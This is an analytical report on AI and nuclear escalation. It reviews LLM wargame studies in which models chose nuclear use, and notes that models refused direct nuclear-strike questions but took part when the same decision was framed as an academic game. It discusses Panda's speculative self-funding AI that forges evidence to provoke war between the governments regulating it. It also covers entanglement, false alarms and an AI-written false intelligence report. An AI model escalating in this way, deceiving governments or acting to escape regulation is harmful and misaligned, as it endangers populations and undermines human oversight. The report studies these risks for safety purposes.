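GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is probably the most important result for testing, because a model that looks safe in one kind of exercise may behave differently in another. But the deadline may not be the only cause, since the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, such as an enemy about to launch a first strike or overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects.

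In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game ended in war when the agents learned that it would last exactly ten periods, compared with 65% of games in the basic version. Game theorists would expect something like this, since a player who knows the game is about to end has little future cooperation to lose. Military orders often set deadlines, so a headquarters could produce the same effect without meaning to.

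### Repeat tests and newer models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and others found similar escalation in 12 models newer than the ones Rivera's team used, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

A partial replication suggests that escalation is easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 2024 game with one small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before each move cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

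The results don't fully support that claim. Each version ran only ten times, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. If adding fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, other wording can presumably increase it, and a commander under attack may not write the wording that reduces it.

The largest recent test had less alarming results than the tournament. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Some of the team work for Scale AI, which sells planning agents to the military. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

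These are single questions with no opponent, whereas a crisis involves many decisions. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each of 16 separate turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would choose it at least once in 26% of games. The rate in the tournament was far higher, so something about the game itself must have raised it.

The models' answers on the benchmark were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

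Prompt wording also affects how later models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland, without nuclear weapons, played by eight models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Text that primed the models for coercion raised the share of escalatory moves from 10.7% to 28.6%, with an increase in all eight models. Text about binding rules of international law brought the share back to 10.9%.

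The newest models have had only informal tests. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery about to kill 1,000 civilians on their side, if the strike would also kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This is one blogger's experiment with a conventional strike, but Sonnet's gap is too wide to be due to chance, and it fits the benchmark's finding that the countries' names affect the answers.

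### Compared with people

Payne ran no games with human players, so the tournament can't show that the models were more warlike than people would be under the same rules. The most direct comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others, which presented a crisis between the United States and China to language models and national security experts, though without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, it showed that the models can be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' responses shift when the scenario changes.

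Rivera and colleagues also found it unusual that most of their models so rarely de-escalated, since people in similar games tend to be more cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, told Politico that it was almost as if "the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

People in wargames are not always restrained, though. Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so neither human nor AI games can be checked against a real one.

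Armed forces are more likely to have people and AI agents make decisions together than to rely on either alone. AI-only games leave out the person who might reject an agent's advice or accept it too easily. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to this arrangement, using wargames to study how people with at least ten years of national security experience handle crises between nuclear powers that use AI.

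### Does the escalation come from the models or the games?

Payne's prompts push the models hard towards nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini chose full war only once, in this scenario. The other scenarios are milder, but in several the models were told that backing down would bring further losses, which helps explain why no model made concessions.

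The scoring also rewards escalation, because the side that picks the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap. Once either side has used a nuclear weapon, threats against cities count for much more. The game counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose full war on the same turn, so a country that launches alone can still win. A real country would have to reckon with its enemy's second-strike force. The models didn't receive the scores, but they could learn what worked from the changes in territory.

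The models behaved differently under the same rules, so their own tendencies matter, though we can't tell from the games how much. Given the same first-strike prompt as the others, Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence might be wrong. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose not to escalate as the other models did, and it lost to them every time.

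League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to separate the causes of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players set their own aims in a border crisis and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side instead received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and suggest next running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the objectives and the menu.

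If they are right about objectives, earlier studies showed less about the models' own tendencies than their headlines suggested. But that would give armed forces little reassurance, because military agents always have objectives. An agent told to settle a dispute on its own side's terms is closer to a real planning agent than one left to choose its own objective.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the training data instead. Models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible but untested. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. That is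 a strong reason not to use such games to predict human crises, but it matters much less when a headquarters uses them to test models it plans to deploy.

A model may escalate because it treats the exercise as a game in which nobody dies. Rivera's team tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions had real consequences, but nobody can be sure the models responded as they would in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will show restraint in another.

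In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think-tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like the King's College tournament offer little insight into how real crises escalate. To make the simulations more realistic, Keay supplied a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran it hundreds of times through detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use still occurred, typically when a side was about to lose the conventional war, but it usually stayed limited. Most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

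Keay is right that a model should face realistic choices before anyone draws conclusions about real wars, but the results are inconclusive. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises reached similar conclusions, but some agreement was likely because the model had been given lessons from wargames. A detailed scenario can also get its details wrong. And limited nuclear use in a simulation is hardly comforting if an agent's advice helps to start it.

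Historical crises also make realistic scenarios, but their outcomes are in the models' training data. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports that 93% of the paths in a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis ended in de-escalation, as the real one did. This result may reflect good judgement or recall of the real outcome. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened before.

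Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model refereeing a wargame may also create escalation that no player chose, because it decides the results of each move. Rivera's game had such a referee, while Payne's used fixed rules to settle territory. Matlin thinks no wargame run with language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable case for its safety, and that for now such games should be used to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. That limit seems sensible because a game can expose a model's dangerous tendencies, but a peaceful result in one game doesn't show that the model will be safe in the next crisis.

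### One model for each country

In both the 2024 experiment and Payne's tournament, a single model made all of a country's decisions. Payne's model worked through several stages on each turn, but without an orchestrator, specialists or a critic. The eight agents in the 2024 game formed a multi-agent system because they affected one another, but each played a separate country, and they did not divide up a mission.

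These experiments therefore don't test how multiple agents coordinate a military operation. A team of agents might escalate less than a single model if a critic agent caught dangerous plans, or more if an agent left a warning out of a summary, which can happen in any team of agents. To find out, researchers would need to compare games played by a team of agents on each side with the same games played by one model per side.

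Payne's models chose from a list that explicitly ranged from peace to nuclear war. An agent that assigns search areas to drones has no such list, so it might send a drone over a nuclear base, and nothing in its instructions would mark that as an escalation.

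## How a conventional mission can threaten nuclear forces

A conventional attack can unintentionally weaken an opponent's nuclear forces because many states use the same sensors, communication links, bases or weapons for conventional and nuclear missions. This sharing is called entanglement. Cold War strategists already feared that a conventional campaign might convince its target that a nuclear attack was coming and that it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) and Talmadge's article *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) among the most important works on the subject.

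### What the two kinds of force share

The American AEHF satellites, built to keep working in a nuclear war, carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that parts of the American nuclear network also run over commercial infrastructure. An enemy that wants to stop American ships and aircraft from communicating therefore has an ordinary military reason to attack links that nuclear forces use.

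Sensors create the same problem. The American early-warning network detects both conventional and nuclear missile launches, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of its radars overlap with missile defence. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes on such shared equipment "incidental attacks" when they aim only to win the conventional war.

A state can become more entangled without changing anything itself. Acton's example is an American conventional weapon that glides to its target after a rocket launches it. Russia's ground radars would mostly miss the weapon, so Russia's best means of detecting the launch would be its early-warning satellites. Those satellites may have had no part in conventional war before, but the new weapon would give the United States a reason to attack them.

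Many missiles, including Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting for conventional DF-26s and mistakenly destroying nuclear-armed ones. Better image recognition wouldn't prevent this, because correctly identifying the truck doesn't reveal which kind of warhead its missile carries.

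Conventional and nuclear weapons can also share a base. In March 2025 Ukrainian drones hit a store of cruise missiles at Engels, a Russian bomber base. Russia fires missiles of these types at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia may keep about 200 nuclear weapons for its bombers at Engels and one other base.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, describes three ways that attacks on shared command equipment could lead to nuclear war. One is the old fear of losing nuclear weapons before using them, and the paper adds two more. In "misinterpreted warning", the target mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. The "damage-limitation window" can lead to escalation even if the target reads the attack correctly. A state that is losing its warning sensors may fear that it will soon be unable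 to limit the damage if the war turns nuclear, so it escalates while it still can.

### How American command networks connect with NC3

The Pentagon wants to connect the sensors and forces of all its services through an approach called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, in which AI helps commanders decide faster. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) sets out five lines of work, and the fourth is to integrate the new network with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The summary gives this line a single sentence, which limits integration to cases "where appropriate" without explaining what those are.

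Some connection between nuclear and conventional forces is unavoidable, since nuclear bombers need tankers, bases and intelligence that conventional forces also use. Their chains of command also overlap, because an air headquarters under Strategic Command is responsible for both nuclear and conventional strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Public documents don't show how much data now passes between the nuclear and conventional networks, so they are better evidence of the Pentagon's intentions than of what it has built.

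Sharing equipment with conventional forces can also make nuclear forces safer. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, quote General Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command ran across 400 of them. Losing one would hardly matter. But an enemy fighting a conventional war might have reason to attack any of the 400, so attacks on nuclear command would be more common, though each would do less damage. That looks like a good trade as long as the owner can tell how much of the network still works. According to Acton, however, cost-cutting after the Cold War reduced the number of backups in the US nuclear network while its reliance on shared equipment grew.

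### Three steps, each with its own approval

Suppose Red's truck-mounted missiles threaten Blue's convoys in a strait, and Blue uses three AI agents in its campaign against the missiles. No similar campaign is on the public record.

| Agent | Proposal | Conventional purpose | Effect on Red's nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Attack two radars | Open a corridor for aircraft | One radar also warns of missile attack |
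| Communications | Disrupt a satellite link | Stop Red from passing targets to its trucks | The link also carries nuclear orders |
| Undersea | Follow submarines with uncrewed vehicles | Protect the convoys from torpedoes | Some of the submarines carry nuclear missiles |

A different officer approves each proposal, each with good reason. Within a few hours, Red can see less of the sky, has trouble contacting its nuclear forces and finds vehicles following its submarines. A disarming strike, an attack that destroys a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them, might begin this way.

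Some simple probability shows how the three steps combine. Suppose Red's leaders start out thinking there is a 1% chance that Blue is preparing a disarming strike, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each step is five times as likely if Blue is preparing such a strike as it is if Blue is fighting a conventional war. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, Red multiplies the odds by that ratio, $L$, for each step it sees:

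$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

After any one step, the odds are 5 to 99, or a 4.8% chance. After two they are 25 to 99, or 20.2%, and after all three they are 125 to 99, or 55.8%. If $R$ is the rise in Red's suspicion in percentage points, then

$$R(1,2,3) = 54.8 \;>\; R(1)+R(2)+R(3) = 3 \times 3.8 = 11.4$$

If three agents each counted only the risk from their own step, their scores would add up to about a fifth of the real total. The last step adds 35.6 points, more than nine times as much as the first. Adding separate scores is a particularly bad method here because the added risk grows with each step, the reverse of the diminishing marginal gain that helps drone auctions settle.

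The multiplication assumes that the three steps would be unrelated in a conventional war. This is too simple, because air campaigns often hit radars and communications together, and Red's officers know that. If Red learns nothing new from the broken link after losing the radar, its suspicion ends at 20.2% instead of 55.8%. That is still a rise of 19.2 points, compared with the 11.4 the agents would report. A country can also be suspicious without being close to launching, especially if it is confident that its second-strike force would survive.

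Suppose Blue forbids any agent to raise Red's suspicion by more than 5 points. All three proposals pass, at 3.8 points each. To keep Red's suspicion below 5% after three steps, Blue would have to cap each step at about 0.7 points, which would also block a lot of work that is harmless by itself. A better limit would apply to what each step adds to those already under way. The undersea agent would then have to stop, but only if it had information about the radars and the satellite link. Attacks on satellites are often so secret that the people planning an undersea patrol would not hear of them. A common-cause error could defeat even this limit, for example if the agents' shared database listed the missile-warning radar only as an air-defence radar.

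Human staffs can miss such combinations too, but they normally have time to look for them. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Klare and Liang assume that officers planning a limited attack would check carefully whether it would put pressure on the enemy's nuclear forces. They warn that this check could be missed if both the planning software and the weapons are partly autonomous. The Pentagon's command strategy would add to the danger because it calls for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". Officers would therefore approve some actions before knowing what else would be happening when an event triggered them.

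The other side may also lack a coherent picture of events. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, points out that ministries within one government can judge the same incident differently, and that incidents which seem minor separately can build up until a state treats them as an attack. Red's navy might see only the vehicles and its air force only the lost radar. The most alarming interpretation would then form in the leader's office, where the reports are combined and few people may know much about air corridors.

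### Can machines find submarines and mobile launchers?

The undersea agent's vehicles worry Red only if they might actually find missile submarines. Shanahan's argument that AI could weaken confidence in second-strike forces also depends on whether AI might actually find those submarines and mobile launchers on land.

The sea still protects submarines well. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and navies have spent decades making missile submarines quiet. Laser detection and magnetic sensors might one day help, but Klare and Liang consider both immature. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor.

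The sea is also very large. Suppose an underwater vehicle travels at 10 km an hour and can detect a submarine up to 1 km away on either side. It would search 480 square kilometres a day, so a hundred such vehicles would take about three weeks to cover a million square kilometres once. Meanwhile, the submarine would be moving, quite possibly into water they had already searched.

Navies could instead wait where submarines have to pass. Some analysts have suggested filling important straits with swarms of underwater drones. Submarines are easier to find there. In September 2025 Japan's navy spotted a Russian Borei-class missile submarine in the La Perouse Strait for the first time. But a navy can't tell from one sighting where the submarine will be a week later. A small vehicle with a limited battery would struggle to follow a submarine that can sustain a higher speed for months. It would also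 have trouble reporting what it found, because sound carries little data underwater and a vehicle that surfaces to use its radio may lose contact with the submarine.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. If it had an independent 90% chance of tracking each of four submarines at sea, it would miss at least one about a third of the time. A single Borei submarine carries 16 missiles with four to six warheads each, or 64 to 96 warheads in all, so a rational leader would not attack at those odds.

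Mobile launchers are in more danger than submarines because cameras, radar and radio all work in air. Klare and Liang expect launchers to become vulnerable first. Finding them requires constant surveillance and a good knowledge of their routines. Klare and Liang think swarms of reconnaissance drones could help with both, together with software that combines radar, satellite and electronic data.

Even so, searching for rare targets produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 9,900 other large trucks. Software that recognises 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of the other trucks produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts are wrong. Checking the alerts takes time, during which the launchers can drive away or hide in tunnels. The defender can also add decoys and shoot down the drones.

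SIPRI's 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, by Chernavskikh and Palayer, concludes that the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced nuclear states will probably survive in the near term, but that smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. That seems right for now, but it depends on sensors whose real performance is secret, and AI has been improving quickly.

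A search for missile launchers can cause trouble long before it is able to find them. SIPRI's paper suggests that China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons. Klare and Liang write that if a military power showed in an exercise or a regional war that its swarms could destroy missile launchers, other nuclear powers might put more warheads on missiles that they could launch on warning of an attack. That would leave less time to discover a false alarm. During a crisis, reconnaissance drones deep inside a country could raise the pressure to escalate even if they found nothing, particularly if the defenders mistook them for armed ones.

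### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

A country without nuclear weapons has already destroyed part of a nuclear power's strategic force with cheap drones. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used trucks inside Russia to launch small drones at several air bases, in an operation it called Spider Web. Ukrainian officials said the operation used 117 drones and took 18 months to prepare.

Ukraine claims far more damage than outsiders have confirmed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* puts the total at 41 aircraft hit. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, compares videos with satellite images from before and after the attack and counts 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Janes and Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) both list the 12 as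 seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft. American officials thought the attack had destroyed "around 10". The figure of 12 has much better support than the 41, though some of the difference arises because the 41 counts all aircraft hit and the 12 counts only those destroyed.

AI seems to have played a supporting role in the operation. Ukraine's security service says the drones used a mix of AI and manual control, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Janes thinks it likely that human pilots, perhaps in Ukraine, took over near the targets. Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the AI consisted of simple algorithms, not large language models, and was reportedly trained on images of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums. The technology news site dev.ua also concludes that the operation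 was not fully autonomous. None of these accounts describes the drones exchanging information or dividing up the targets among themselves, so on the public evidence this was neither a swarm nor a multi-agent system. The operation shows what cheap drones can do to nuclear-capable aircraft parked in the open, but it provides very little evidence about AI agents.

Russia's defence ministry acknowledged fires at bases in two regions and claimed to have repelled the attacks in three, including one of those two. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Wan found no such clamour among officials. Russia moved its aircraft instead. Satellite images since the attack show most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, a base in Russia's far east, while the newer Tu-160 bombers are spread across several airfields.

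Russia's doctrine might have suggested a harsher reaction. In 2024 Russia explicitly added drones to the air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. The revised doctrine also covers aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) offers two explanations for Russia's restraint. Strategic bombers make up only 12–13% of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, so losing several of them did not threaten its ability to retaliate. Russia had also used the bombers for years to fire conventional missiles in Syria and Ukraine, which made them ordinary targets.

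Starchak goes further and argues that, in practice, attacking these bombers no longer risks nuclear retaliation. One case can't support that. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so Moscow had little reason to read the attack as the start of a disarming strike. In the probability example, Red's starting suspicion would have been close to zero, and would still have been small after being multiplied by five. Ukrainian drones have also struck a Russian early-warning radar, according to SIPRI's paper. If the United States had carried out both attacks in the same week, while its vehicles were following Russian submarines, Moscow would have had much more reason to suspect a disarming strike.

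According to Starchak, Russian planners built no shelters for the bombers partly because they thought nobody would risk provoking a nuclear response by attacking them. The attack undermined that assumption. Starchak warns that Russia may now make up for its losses by strengthening other parts of its nuclear forces without outside monitoring. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, was valid only until February 2026.

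### Could a third party provoke a nuclear crisis?

Ukraine reportedly told no one, including the United States, about the operation beforehand. Wan takes this as a sign of how strongly a third country can affect relations between nuclear powers, since Moscow might have concluded that the West was involved. Ukraine was defending itself and had no interest in a nuclear war. But strategists have long worried that a third party might deliberately set two nuclear powers against each other, a scenario they call catalytic nuclear war. They have usually had in mind small nuclear states, allies that want a stronger power's help, and terrorists.

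The essay *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that acts without direction from any state and earns enough money to pay for its own computing, so it no longer depends on people to keep it running. If two governments were both trying to regulate the computers it runs on, it might provoke a crisis between them to weaken both. It could do this without accessing a nuclear system, for example by publishing false evidence that one side was moving its warheads, forging messages between the two governments, or paying armed groups to attack across a disputed border.

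This is speculation, and Panda presents it that way under the subtitle "Humor me for a second". No one has publicly shown an AI that supports itself in this way, and Panda writes only that one is probably getting closer. The AI would also need a goal that a crisis would serve, and two governments would have to fall for the deception even though they would presumably have capable AI systems of their own to check the evidence. Panda concedes this last point for the false-evidence scenario.

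Parts of the idea have more support. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed that AI-made falsehoods can spread widely during a conflict between nuclear powers. Mainstream media on both sides broadcast AI-generated material about victories that had not happened, and the Indian military spent substantial resources on countering such stories. The episode doesn't show that an AI chose to spread the falsehoods, or that they brought nuclear war closer.

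Cortino and Murphy describe another danger that doesn't require an AI to act independently. Someone could use AI in cyberattacks on parts of a nuclear command network, and the victim might both mistake them for the start of a larger attack and blame the wrong country. In a similar scenario in Panda's essay, a government detects a rogue AI during a crisis and concludes that its enemy is controlling the AI. This scenario requires less of the AI than any other in the essay, because the danger comes mostly from the government's mistake.

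## What AI agents change in nuclear warning and advice

When a government mistakes an incident for the start of an attack, the cause is usually the information its leaders received. Information about a possible nuclear attack reaches them in stages. Sensors detect heat or a radar echo, software combines the readings, officers judge whether they amount to a threat, and someone summarizes the result in a briefing. AI could be used at any of these steps, and the United States has introduced it at the first two.

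| Step | In use in the United States | Sought or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rule-based software that identifies launches and works out the missiles' paths | Learned filters that remove false tracks and spot faulty sensors |
| Fusion | Software that merges data from hundreds of sensors | Fusion within seconds, with results for people and for other machines |
| Assessment | Officers who check what the software reports | Automatic use of intelligence about an enemy's readiness |
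| Briefing | Human advisers and a printed handbook | An interactive adviser that recommends options |
| Decision | The President alone | Official policy rules AI out, though a few analysts want an automatic system |

### What exists and what is planned

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch, and human operators then validate the finding. They also describe Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Those data used to sit in separate systems, so NORAD could not see them all together.

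Based on these descriptions, neither tool is an AI agent. Public reporting doesn't show whether nuclear command uses language models at all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which records a workshop of 30 specialists. They thought much of the American system was too old to adopt modern AI immediately.

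The most ambitious plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) that closed on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that takes in live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports, and displays the result within five seconds, preferably two. The alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an "automated" workflow, so whoever installs the software decides how much checking the alerts get.

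The call doesn't mention nuclear forces. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects it with missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Five seconds makes sense for them, because firing an interceptor at nothing does much less harm than letting a missile through. In a nuclear briefing, a false alert could do far more harm. Since some radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, an alert designed for missile defence could easily end up being used for nuclear warning.

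Uses of AI at the briefing stage are still only ideas. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT, a former deputy director on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes a series of small steps. The President's printed handbook of nuclear options could move to a tablet, which could then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Next, the tablet could offer information that the President seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally it could recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

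The most important change comes when the tablet starts offering unrequested information. Software then partly decides what the President sees, whereas before, the President or a staff officer decided what to look up. American policy may already restrict this. In a 2025 statement that Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command promised to keep a person in the loop whenever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. If "informing" has its ordinary meaning, a person must approve any important AI summary before it reaches the President. But the promise leaves unclear whether that person must read the original reports or only the summary.

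Other uses carry less risk. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance records, which are spread across 60 disconnected systems. A mistake there could keep a missile out of service, but it would not produce a false warning of attack.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A mistake in ordinary intelligence can come closer to causing military action than a maintenance error can. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to generate a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but it circulated across the American military. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN, citing unnamed sources.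 The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

Biddle's title overstates the evidence. China might have responded to an interception with only a protest, and people eventually caught the mistake. The case also involved one analyst and a language model, not a team of agents. Still, it is the best public evidence that AI-written text can pass from an analyst to the people planning to use force. Shanahan had warned that AI in and around nuclear command might give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, and in this case people trusted the analyst's report enough to set an operation in motion.

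A false report like this could also affect missile warning, even though it is not about missiles, because officers who believe a crisis is under way will take an alarm more seriously.

### What one alarm means

Some illustrative numbers show how much the starting belief matters. Suppose that whenever a warning system checks for an attack, the chance that one is under way is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is none. Over ten million checks there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alarm is real is

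$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. A good detector still produces mostly false alarms when attacks are this rare.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, which is the 99% chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the 0.1% chance of an alarm when there is no attack. A second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again only if it comes from evidence independent of the first.

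| Evidence | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 0.001% |
| One alarm | 1% |
| One alarm, then a second from an independent sensor | 91% |
| One alarm, then a second agent that reads the same faulty feed | 1% |
| One alarm, while an equally good independent sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |

The second agent adds no evidence because it would raise the alarm whether or not there was an attack. This is a common-cause error, and on a screen it may look the same as the third row, with two agents confirming the attack. The display could also mislead a hurried reader. If the software labels its alert "99% confidence" because it detects 99% of attacks, the reader will think the chance of an attack is 99% when it is 1%.

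Even a small overlap in the causes of two sensors' false alarms can make their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as a bug in the software that processes data from both. If both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is then only about 9%, compared with 91% for fully independent sensors. An AI model that fuses infrared and radar data could be such a shared cause. The satellites and radars would still rely on different physics, but every reading would pass through the same model before reaching the officers.

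Intelligence changes how likely an attack seems before any alarm sounds. Suppose an agent summarises recent reports and concludes that an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual. A single alarm would then suggest about a 50% chance of a real attack, even if the summary is wrong and the alarm is a routine false one.

Counting the same intelligence twice is worse. Long suggests that AI could quickly add information about an enemy's readiness and patrols to its assessment of an alarm. That could be useful, since an alarm is more likely to be real when the enemy's forces are on alert. But if the fused score already includes that information and another agent mentions it separately in the briefing, the leader may apply it again. In the example, this raises the leader's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real from about 50% to 99%. The leader could be badly misled in this way even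 if every statement in the briefing were true. DIU's requirement that the software record where its data came from would help, if the final summary keeps that record.

### 1979, 1980 and 1983

Both kinds of error in the example, a fault in the sensor and a fault between the sensor and the screen, have caused real false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. They all took their data from the same NORAD computers, where a training scenario had got into the live system, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. Fighter aircraft and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not on board. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a missile.

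On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar corrupted the messages that reported the number of incoming missiles to command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number kept changing and differed between command posts, which made officers suspicious. Once again, the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

In both American cases the sensors worked correctly, and the errors arose in computers further along the warning chain. Agents that fuse or summarise warning data would sit in the same part of the chain. Officers could resolve the alarms because they could still check the sensors, which were independent of the fault. A briefing agent that described the false attack more clearly would not have helped them, and in 1980 it might have done harm if it had merged the contradictory numbers into one plausible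 estimate.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to resolve because the error came from the satellites themselves. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds led them to report one American missile launch and then four more. US-Soviet relations were bad, as the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States, so the lack of radar detections was little evidence of a false alarm at first. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, nevertheless reported a false alarm to his superiors.

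Petrov later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust a satellite system that had entered service only the year before. He treated the five launches as one piece of evidence from a doubtful source. He also considered how a war would probably start, which was not in the sensor data. A program that counted each reported launch as independent confirmation would have become more certain with every one.

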